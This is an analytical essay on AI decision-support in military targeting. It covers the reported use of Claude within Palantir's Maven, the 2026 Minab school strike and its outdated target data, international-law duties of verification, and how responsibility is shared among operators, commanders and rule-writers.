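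CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents and interviews with people who had worked on the project. It reports that the model answers questions in ordinary language, looks for patterns across thousands of detections, and helps analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The function it describes that is closest to legal work is a policy library for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

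The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes further than any of these and credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS gives a similar number for targets struck with the help of Maven as a whole, so The Decoder may have credited Claude with the whole system's work.

Livingstone's claim is still possible, though unconfirmed. Palantir's list of functions is not exhaustive, and one of its tools, Maven Logic, lets users build their own functions on top of a language model without writing code. A headquarters could have used Maven Logic to draft legal paragraphs without that function appearing on any list. Another company's model may take over whatever Claude did, because the Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products after a dispute over the terms of its use.

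### How a school stayed on a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. On the morning of the attack, teachers had just begun sending pupils home because the war had started, and many parents had not yet arrived. According to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building, though some Iranian officials and news reports described three strikes.

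Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures. Iranian reports within hours of the strike gave 40 and 51 deaths, and by 11 March Iranian officials had put the toll at 175 or more. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final count of 156, replacing a previously reported 168.

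The building had once been part of the IRGC naval base next door. The New York Times found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's investigation, which Shrivastav summarises, dates the walls and separate entrances to about 2017. By then or soon afterwards, the watchtowers had gone, the walls were blue and pink, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

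The main US target database did not change. According to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as military. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries the Washington Post's reporting, cites people familiar with the strike who said the building itself was on a target list. The missiles therefore probably went where planners aimed them. Amnesty International concluded the same from the damage, because guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound.

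In 2019, an intelligence analyst noted that the site looked different, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

The same article reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. Bloomberg found that images from around 2018 already showed brightly painted structures and a football field. If both reports are right, even the old image should have shown signs of a school. In that case, the problem was both that nobody had a recent image and that nobody compared the old one with the label in the database.

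Published accounts describe no other warning about this building, but there had been warnings about the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

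The problem is older than Maven. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the CIA's staff was "spread thin".

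### The checks before the strike

Several people could have caught the error in the final days. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process, citing former military officials. The compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

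It is also unclear whether Central Command requested target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Officers are expected to update older Defense Intelligence Agency records with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. By March, investigators had not established why nobody had double-checked the data.

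Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for such work after 2022 and later eliminated the positions. Politico's figures, which Livingstone cites, show slightly smaller cuts, of about 90% at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre and from ten people to one in Central Command's casualty assessment team.

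Defense One argues that Maven let staff generate targets faster than people could validate them. That may explain why nobody caught the mistake in February 2026, but not why the analyst's note failed to reach the database during the previous seven years, when there was no rush to strike Minab. Slower targeting would have given reviewers more time with the record, but they would still have needed a reason to doubt it.

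The UN mission treated the failure to verify as a legal matter, since the law requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" and that the failure went "beyond mere negligence". The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

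Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission named. Anzalone quotes it as naming "an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians, as does Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) instead quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". These are separate crimes, since the first concerns failing to distinguish military from civilian targets and the second concerns aiming at something civilian.

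The United States has acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had done it, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press report on 95.5 WSB. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, and there was no sign of a release by early December. Officials had planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026).

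### Whether people or software failed

The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed human analysts for missing the new walls and entrances, and for either missing the public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than a human-led system, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

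Bloomberg's investigation in September complicated this. It drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, including people involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. As EconoTimes summarises it, Maven included a site that military records labelled as an IRGC facility among those recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff then trusted the recommendations too much. Work on the list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision.

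The two accounts differ on how Maven was used. Albergotti wrote that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, while Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended a fixed site already in the records. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because it came later and drew on people closer to the inquiry. Still, people whose own checks failed have a reason to blame the software, and the inquiry that could settle the matter has not been published.

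The accounts of what caused the deaths are easier to reconcile. People left a false entry in a database, the software turned it into a recommendation, and some staff trusted it more than they should have. Crootof's argument fits this account best. She blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it, but adds that AI can quickly spread the effects of bad data and make the results seem more reliable than they are.

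Maven's speed and polish could have made the old record look newer than it was. People would be somewhat suspicious of an entry in a 1980s database, but they might not question the same entry on a live map, beside current drone video and a ranked list of weapons. This is speculation about what the staff saw, but it would explain how they could trust the recommendation without asking when anyone had last looked at the building.

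### One false entry, several correct citations

No published account shows what justification, if any, staff read before the strike. What follows is inference from the reported facts. Suppose that Maven had contained a perfect rule engine and that an officer had received this:

> The rules permit a strike on this building. The target database lists it as an IRGC naval facility, which is a military objective. The building is not on the no-strike list. Staff expect few civilian deaths because it is inside a military compound. The commander has authority to approve the strike.

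A lawyer could check every rule behind this paragraph and find that the engine had applied it correctly. The law allows attacks on military objectives, and the engine did search the no-strike list. But the first three findings could agree because they all depend on the same false entry. If the database records a building as a naval facility, staff have no reason to add it to a list of schools, and they will estimate casualties as if it were a barracks.

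A rule requiring two sources might not have helped either. An officer could count the agency's database entry as one source and Maven's recommendation as another, even though Maven had relied on that entry. To count independent sources, the software has to record where each one got its information.

A faithful explanation would not have prevented the strike either. If Bloomberg's sources are right, "Maven recommended this site because the target database lists it as an IRGC facility" would have accurately described what produced the recommendation. That explanation would have helped only an officer who then asked how old the listing was.

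Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Better citations to the rules could do little about those cases unless they also exposed how weak the facts were.

### What the justification would have needed to show

Provenance is the record of where a fact came from, when someone observed it and who confirmed it. With the provenance that journalists have since pieced together, the justification might have read:

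> The Defense Intelligence Agency's record lists this building as an IRGC naval facility. The image used dates from 2019, and nobody has compared it with a current one. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, and the note remains unresolved. There is no record of target vetting, a civilian-harm review or a search of public sources.

This version cites no additional rule, but it gives the officer several reasons to hesitate.

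A check on the date has to use the right one, because a database can hold several. One field might show when a camera last photographed the building, another when an analyst last interpreted the image, and another when somebody last opened the record. If a rule required an observation from the past year for any fixed target, the image from 2019 would fail. But staff had reviewed the building several times without updating its record, so a program that used "last reviewed" instead of "last observed" might have marked the entry as current.

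If the screen had shown that the classification rested only on the database entry, an officer would have known that Maven's recommendation added nothing to that entry. A link to the image would also have helped, because a sports field is easier to recognise than an error in a target code.

The analyst's note would have been the most useful item and the hardest to supply, because it was in an unconnected tool. Maven drew on at least 179 sources and, by Bloomberg's account, still recommended the site. It is not public whether any of those sources included the note. More feeds do not help much if the one that contradicts the label is missing or is not matched to the right building.

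The justification could list the databases that were not searched, but the same two or three names would appear under every target, and officers would soon stop reading them. Closing the gap requires connecting the systems, which is slow database work and has little to do with explainable AI.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This check would have taken little effort at Minab, where the school was easy to find online. It would miss schools that nobody had put on a map, and an enemy could try to protect a barracks by listing it as a kindergarten. Reviewers should therefore treat a match as a reason to look again, not as proof that the site is civilian.

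### Whether anyone would have stopped

A reviewer who saw the note would probably have stopped the strike. The doubt in the note concerned one specific building, and a current satellite image would have resolved it in minutes. The base was not going to move, so little would have been lost by leaving one structure off the first day's list. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

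The date alone would probably have helped less. Old observations seem to be common in American target data, and frequent warnings are easier to ignore and much harder to act on than rare ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets rest on an image more than a year old, but only 20 have an unresolved note that contradicts the classification. At half an hour each, investigating the old images would take 300 staff hours, and investigating the notes would take ten. A headquarters at the start of a war might investigate the notes but not the old images.

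The staff's reported behaviour is another reason for doubt. Some of them trusted Maven too much, the civilian-harm specialists were absent, and earlier reviewers had looked at the building without correcting its record. People in that position might have read "no record of target vetting" as paperwork that somebody else would finish, just as the planners of the Belgrade strike had assumed that verification was another agency's job.

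A missing check would therefore have to block the recommendation, as in the depot example, instead of just appearing below it. At Minab, the engine would have blocked the recommendation until an analyst had looked at a recent image and answered the note from 2019. Commanders would want to be able to override the block, since some strikes cannot be delayed. But to do so at Minab, a commander would have had to approve a strike on this particular building with the unanswered note on the screen.

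## What operators and commanders answer for

Suppose an operations officer glances at a justification for ten seconds and passes it to the brigade commander, who approves the strike. The strike kills a family that had moved into the building. The question "Who was responsible?" could mean several things.

Moral blame depends on whether someone acted badly, given what they knew and could have done. Criminal liability requires proof of every element of a defined offence, including the accused's state of mind. Under military discipline, superiors can reprimand an officer or remove them from a post for carelessness that no court would call a crime. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. People can be accountable without having done anything wrong, as a surgeon is when a patient dies in a competent operation.

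Assurances that a human remains "in the loop" tend to blur these meanings. The phrase offers some comfort that a person is accountable in the end, but it sets no minimum for how much that person has to do, as DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop*.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Under other articles, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if their status is unclear, and must presume that the enemy is not using a house or school for military purposes if there is doubt about it.

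The Protocol has 175 parties, including Australia. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined, so the treaty did not bind any of the three countries that went to war in February 2026. Customary law probably did bind them. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) writes that the duty to verify is likely part of customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

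States disagree about what "feasible" means. West (2024) writes in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that Britain and some other delegations took it to mean whatever was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those affecting the operation's success. A commentary on the treaty suggests this is too broad because the mission could then take precedence over civilians. One state's declaration, which the UN agency WIPO reproduces, ties feasibility to "the information and means available at the time".

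On that reading, a justification that cites a rule can add to what the officer has to do. If the screen shows that the latest image is three weeks old, the officer knows this, and if a drone is already overhead, the officer can also get a new one.

Wolf applies the duty to every stage of using the software, including deciding which kinds of people or objects count as targets and choosing the features by which the software recognises them, so the duty does not fall only on the person at the screen. The commander still has to decide whether to rely on the result. Under West's test, the commander may not rely on the software if it is worse than the available people at telling military from civilian targets in that situation, and should use it where feasible if it is better.

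To make that comparison, West thinks a commander needs to know how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system distinguishes them, and how often its data is updated. The commander should also know whether the system leans towards holding fire in ambiguous cases and whether it can follow restrictions in the rules of engagement. A justification for one strike can include the age of the facts used and the restrictions applied, but the commander still needs test results for the rest.

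### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided at the time, not by what investigators learned later. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. This standard protects a commander who made an honest mistake on good evidence, but not one who ignored the evidence.

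The standard matters most for proportionality. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that software will reduce this judgment to arithmetic. One of Dorsey's examples is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a limit on expected civilian deaths that armed forces use when approving strikes. Rule 4 for depot D-17 sets such a limit, and a commander who relies on it alone has not made the judgment the law requires.

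The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, on the US Army's use of AI to return artillery fire, likewise says that the legal risk is greatest when a commander accepts a proportionality assessment that appears already settled. It also says that commanders must become familiar with how these systems work in order to assess information in good faith. A commander who has never asked about the purpose of the limit in Rule 4 would have trouble meeting that requirement.

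### When a mistake becomes a crime

Failing to verify a target breaches the law of armed conflict but is not in itself a war crime. Under the Protocol, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. So is an indiscriminate attack that the attacker knows will cause excessive civilian harm. Prosecutors therefore have to prove the attacker's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element.

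Bo (2026) argues in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means consciously accepting a serious risk, and courts differ on whether it is enough for criminal liability. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness alone may not be enough there.

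The same strike can therefore be a crime or a mistake, depending on what the officer noticed. Suppose the screen displayed a warning that a building might be a school. An officer who overlooked the warning was careless. One who read it and approved the strike anyway was probably reckless, and one who knew the building was a school and targeted it as a school intended to attack civilians. A log of what the screen displayed would not distinguish the first officer from the second, so investigators would need a witness or a record of what the officer opened or wrote.

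### Responsibility for subordinates

A commander who approves an attack is directly responsible for that decision, and may also be liable for what subordinates do, under command responsibility. Under *Article 86* (1977), in the ICRC's treaty database, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of criminal or disciplinary responsibility if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 also requires commanders to make sure subordinates know the rules, and to act when they learn of breaches.

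The doctrine applies to the people who use the software, not to the software itself, which is not a subordinate in this sense and which nobody can discipline. Suppose a log shows that one operator forwarded 60 recommendations in an hour without opening an image. A commander who receives that log has reason to think that the operator is not verifying targets, and could become liable too by doing nothing. But if an operator did everything feasible and was still mistaken, the commander had no breach to prevent.

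### Four decisions about one depot

The D-17 justification shows how these rules might apply to an operations officer who receives it and decides whether to pass it on for approval.

Suppose the justification is sound. The officer checks the dates, opens the drone image and forwards the recommendation. The commander judges that three expected deaths would not be excessive, and three people die. The officer could have known everything the decision was based on. Neither the officer nor the commander has committed an offence, but both must account for the deaths, and the justification helps them do so. An officer who forwarded the recommendation without reading the justification would have reached the same result by luck. A superior who found out should still treat this as a failure, because the next justification might be wrong.

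Now suppose the software contains the programmer's mistake about Rule 3 and checks the age of only the newest source. The screen shows a tick beside the rule, next to a call that is 59 hours and 45 minutes old. The soldiers in the drone image turn out to have been unloading food for displaced families, which a second recent source might have revealed. The officer could have caught the flaw by comparing the call's age with the 48-hour limit. The officer is to blame for missing it, and so is the commander if the same screen was available. The programmer may also be to blame. The officer would most likely be disciplined. A criminal case would need more, such as a message showing that the officer noticed the old call and decided not to mention it.

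The screen may also not show a flaw. Suppose both sources are recent, but the enemy officer on the phone was discussing another depot with a similar name, and a translator assigned the call to D-17. If the operations officer had no reason to doubt the match and no feasible way to check it, they are not to blame, and a court would find no criminal state of mind. The translator may be at fault, or whoever designed a form with nowhere to record uncertainty.

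But a flaw that the screen does not show may still be easy to find. Article 57 requires feasible verification, which can mean more than reading a justification. At Minab, a current satellite image would have shown a school even if the justification had looked perfect. If the officer had time to order a new picture of D-17 or ask for the call's transcript, the lack of an on-screen warning is only a partial excuse.

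Finally, the officer might override a sound recommendation by declining to forward it. The rules permit a strike on D-17 but don't require one, so declining is not a war crime. If shells from the depot kill friendly soldiers the next day, the officer could face moral blame for refusing without a good reason, or discipline for disobeying an order. The justification proves that the officer could have known the recommendation met every rule. Without that justification, the refusal might have looked like ordinary caution.

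This could push officers towards approval. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an officer refuses 100, including 25 of the wrong ones. The officer has halved the number of wrong strikes, but 75 of the 100 refusals will look like mistakes afterwards. If headquarters investigates refusals but not approvals, officers will learn to stop refusing.

Overriding a sound *refusal* is much riskier for the person who does it. If the engine returns "not permitted: one source, two required" and the commander strikes anyway, the record is strong evidence that the commander knew the target had not met the brigade's own standard.

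### Removing the excuse of ignorance

The 60-hour-old call shows how explanations can strengthen accountability. An officer who saw only "D-17, ammunition depot, confidence 0.94" could truthfully say they had no way of knowing the call was old. Once its age is on the screen, an investigator can ask why the officer accepted the call. The same record lets careful officers show what they checked, and makes it harder for superiors to claim they had no information about a subordinate's failures.

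Bo argues that opaque systems could seriously hamper efforts to work out what went wrong and hold anyone accountable. Nobody can say what the officer should have noticed without reconstructing why the software proposed the target.

However, the argument applies only to facts that the officer could have absorbed and acted on. Devitt (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, lists three conditions for moral responsibility: agency over one's decision, knowledge of the circumstances, and the capacity to act as one intends. A justification can supply some of the knowledge, but it cannot give an officer more time or the authority to refuse.

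### Blame for failures beyond the operator's control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Yet a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

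Devitt describes a similar pattern in the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver was on the phone. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the year before, although decades of research had shown that attention wanders when people monitor machines. By Devitt's account, the driver alone bore legal liability. Devitt's military example is the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military punished personnel, but nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems those personnel worked within.

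Rule-citing justifications could make this worse, because every fact on the screen counts as something the operator was told. A vendor worried about blame would have a reason to display everything. If a justification lists 200 facts and the officer has one minute to read it, the officer is unlikely to see a warning in line 140. Investigators should ask whether a trained officer could have found the flaw in the time that headquarters allowed and, if they are unsure, test this with other officers.

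The operators still bear some responsibility. Those at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps, and the Uber driver was supposed to be watching the road. But this objection shows that an inquiry should also examine the managers who cut the crew or ignored the faulty pipe, because they had more control over the conditions that made the mistakes likely.

### Approval without thought

A justification could also protect an officer who deserves blame. After a bad strike, the officer could point to the screen and say every rule was satisfied. Dorsey warns of decisions that are "algorithmically justified" but breach the law. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* raises the broader worry that law meant to protect people is increasingly used to justify destruction, and that decision support software could become a new way of doing this. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence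 in the Military Domain* (2026) predicts that civilian protection will gradually decline as states accept less human judgment and treat probabilities as legal assessments.

This shield is weak in law, because the duty to verify remains with the people who plan and approve the attack, and a citation to Rule 1 does not transfer it to the software. It could be much stronger in practice, since an investigator with 500 strikes to review may close any file with every box ticked. Devitt notes that fluent reasons can persuade people even when they are incomplete, so an officer might approve an attack without much thought and sincerely remember having been convinced.

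The two objections, that operators will get too much blame and that they will get too little, could both be right, because the same justification could have either effect. Officials may use it after a disaster that makes the news to show that the operator had been warned. After an ordinary strike, it may reassure everyone enough that nobody investigates.

One simple defence against both would be to have officers record a check they made outside the justification. For D-17, the entry might read "called the drone unit at 08:50, no civilians seen in the yard". A careful officer would then have evidence of care, and a commander who saw an empty field would know that the recommendation rested on the software alone. Officers could fill the field with stock phrases, so superiors would occasionally have to call the drone unit to confirm an entry.

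### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

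Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, imagining one that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. If the weapon chose to do this on its own, its programmers may not have foreseen it, the commander did not order it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that today's targeting systems also break the premise that lethal force requires a human who can be "identified, interrogated, and held to account".

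West considers fears of an accountability gap overblown. Even without AI, civilian deaths do not always involve a crime, so the useful question is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable. Someone who uses an AI weapon to commit a war crime is as guilty as someone who uses a rifle. Many people help build and use any modern weapon, and investigators already have to sort out their roles. A commander remains liable for a resulting war crime if they did not reasonably understand the system, used it unlawfully, or failed in their duties when it malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it.

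West concedes that unforeseeable software errors may leave no individual criminally liable, and that AI makes such errors more likely. In those cases, West relies on the state's legal responsibility for violations by its armed forces. This comes close to accepting Matthias's argument about individuals, but maintains that the state can still answer for the harm. Government compensation may satisfy a court, but it would not satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow that a person should be answerable for each killing.

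Sparrow's argument is weaker against decision support, because a commander chooses to attack each target. A gap is more likely to arise here because knowledge is divided among several people. Suppose an analyst knows that the record for D-17 is old, a programmer knows that the software ignores the age of records, and the commander knows neither fact. Each of them may have been a little careless, but none knew enough to foresee the deaths, and a criminal court cannot combine their knowledge into one guilty mind. A good justification could narrow this gap by showing someone who can stop the strike both the age of the record and the missing check on the same screen.

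### Ninety seconds at 02:47

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a decision with hardly any time for this. At 02:47, an Australian commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list of dynamic targets. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target's pattern of activity. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's advice.

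The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" After hearing the answer, the commander improvises a question for the ally's staff, then approves the strike. It goes as planned and the estimate of civilian harm proves accurate, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months. According to the article, the commander was lucky to have invented the right process. Published Australian doctrine does not yet set out the standard for such a decision.

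Part of the commander's question has a legal answer. Australia is a party to the Protocol, so Article 57 applies to the Australian who approves the attack, whatever policy the ally follows. To help with the rest, the article suggests five questions for the legal officer to ask, which a unit could adapt:

1. Is this a lawful target on the verification we hold, independent of the AI?
2. Is the attack proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
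3. Where did the data come from, and are there warnings about it, such as a recent update to the model?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, regardless of the ally's standard?
5. If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask?

Thirty seconds allows six seconds per question. With a justification that has good provenance, the legal officer could answer the third almost at once. It would help less with the fourth, because an ally's software would probably cite the ally's rules of engagement, and even a correct citation could be irrelevant to an Australian. The first question deliberately excludes the software's assessment, so the legal officer can answer it in six seconds only if somebody has already verified the target by other means.

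The questions can therefore confirm that people have done the work, but they can't replace it. If nobody on the Australian side has independent verification, the answer to the first question is no, and the commander should not treat the model's confidence as a substitute. Even if 0.94 is an accurate probability, a list of seven such targets has about a 35% chance of containing at least one mistake, assuming independent errors.

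Whether more checking was feasible depends partly on the reason for the ninety-second limit. If the target was about to disappear into a crowded city, the situation imposed it. If headquarters wanted faster approvals, commanders should not be able to excuse poor verification by citing a deadline their own side created. The planners also had sixteen hours, in which they could have put an Australian analyst in the ally's intelligence cell or sent the legal officer the evidence at midnight.

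The Cove's article also proposes a second approver for riskier strikes and for recommendations that come from an ally. This would help if the second approver had their own evidence or time to challenge the first. If both spend ninety seconds reading the same screen, adding a second approver might only make each feel less responsible.

If the strike had killed a family because of an unnoticed error in the sixteen hours of intelligence, a court would probably have found that the commander committed no crime. The army would also have found it hard to justify disciplining the commander, since it had given them no procedure to break. The commander would still have had a duty to explain the decision, and might have borne some moral blame for approving what they could not check. More of the blame would have belonged to those who gave the commander only ninety seconds to decide and no procedure to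 follow.

The article ends with a reminder that officers can say no. Their superiors have to make that a realistic option. If the commander lets the target go at 02:48 because nobody can answer the first question, those superiors should treat the refusal as a proper decision, even if the target later turns out to have been genuine.

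## What the people who write and encode the rules answer for

The Australian commander at 02:47 chose whether to strike, but other people had chosen the ninety-second deadline, the model and the rules of engagement. Rule-writers draft, approve or encode the rules a system applies. One of their decisions can affect hundreds of strikes, yet an investigation that starts from a single strike may never reach them.

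### Five decisions behind one depot

Before the operations officer saw the justification for D-17, at least five people or teams had helped to determine what it would say.

The senior commander who issued the rules of engagement chose two sources instead of three, 48 hours instead of 24, and a limit of five expected deaths for the brigade commander. The senior commander could foresee that some buildings would change use within 48 hours, and staff could have estimated how many. Legal responsibility applies more directly to this person than to the others. Anyone who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for the order, and command responsibility covers failures to stop subordinates' breaches. But if a rule is lawful and still too loose, the worst likely consequence is a reprimand.

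A legal adviser reviewed the draft and could foresee misreadings, such as an officer treating the limit of five as a finding that five deaths would be proportionate. The adviser faces few consequences if that happens, because the commander remains responsible for decisions made on legal advice. A lawyer who knowingly helped with a criminal order could be prosecuted as an accomplice. One who wrote a careless opinion would normally face professional or military discipline at most, and few people outside the headquarters would read the opinion.

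An engineer turned the text into code or a prompt for a language model. Engineers decide what ambiguous words mean, often without noticing that they are making a legal choice. The programmer who applied Rule 3 only to the newest source decided, in effect, that a 60-hour-old call could help to justify an attack. Testing one case with an old source and a new one would have exposed the mistake. A military engineer answers to a commanding officer, while a contractor's engineer answers to a company, which answers to the defence ministry under a contract. If that contract defines a defect as a departure from the written specification, a company that followed a bad specification approved by the ministry has done what it promised.

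Staff set the thresholds. Suppose the image model scores each building from 0 to 1, and the software counts an image as a source if the score is above 0.8. Whoever picked 0.8 decided how many bakeries the officer would see labelled as depots. These staff can foresee the error rate better than anyone, because they choose the threshold by looking at test results. They are easy to overlook because a threshold looks like a technical setting, so it may never go to a lawyer, and someone can change it in an afternoon.

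The vendor updates the model, knowing that each new version will get some cases wrong that the old one got right. But it may not know which orders the software supports, since most rules of engagement are secret. The vendor is accountable mainly through its contract.

State responsibility covers the work of all five, because a state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever wrote their software. A claim against the state might bring compensation for a family killed at D-17, but it would not make whoever picked 0.8 explain why.

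### Fewer choices for the operator

The case for holding rule-writers responsible is that specific rules change who meets the conditions for moral responsibility. The conditions in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) include agency, knowledge, capacity and the ability to foresee the consequences.

If an officer is ordered to "attack a depot only if you are satisfied that it holds ammunition" and gets this wrong, the officer has misjudged the evidence. An officer who correctly applies the four depot rules instead makes hardly any judgment about how much evidence is enough, because the person who wrote "two sources within 48 hours" has already made it. If the officer applies the rules correctly to accurate reports and the building turns out to be a shelter, the fault is probably in the rules.

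Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, compare this with an investor who sets prices in advance for buying and selling shares. The investor may be asleep when a trade happens, but we still attribute the trade to them. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said something similar about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The National (2024) quotes him as saying that if things are going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules".

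Even if the argument is right, the officer operating the system may still be to blame, because the rule-writer can bear more responsibility without the officer bearing less. The officer can also refuse a strike that the rules permit, though how much that freedom matters depends on the officer's time, information and training.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwaiti time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot is a weapon, but that night it worked much like decision support, because its computer classified the aircraft and its crew decided to fire.

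The Tornado had just begun its descent when its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft using the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

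The Board identified eight contributory factors. The last column of this table is an inference from its findings.

| Factor | What the Board found | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the known Iraqi threat | Whoever programmed the criteria or should have adapted them for Iraq |
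| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | The authority that issued them |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Doctrine writers and trainers |
| Isolated battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the crew could not see the wider air picture | Whoever deployed it |
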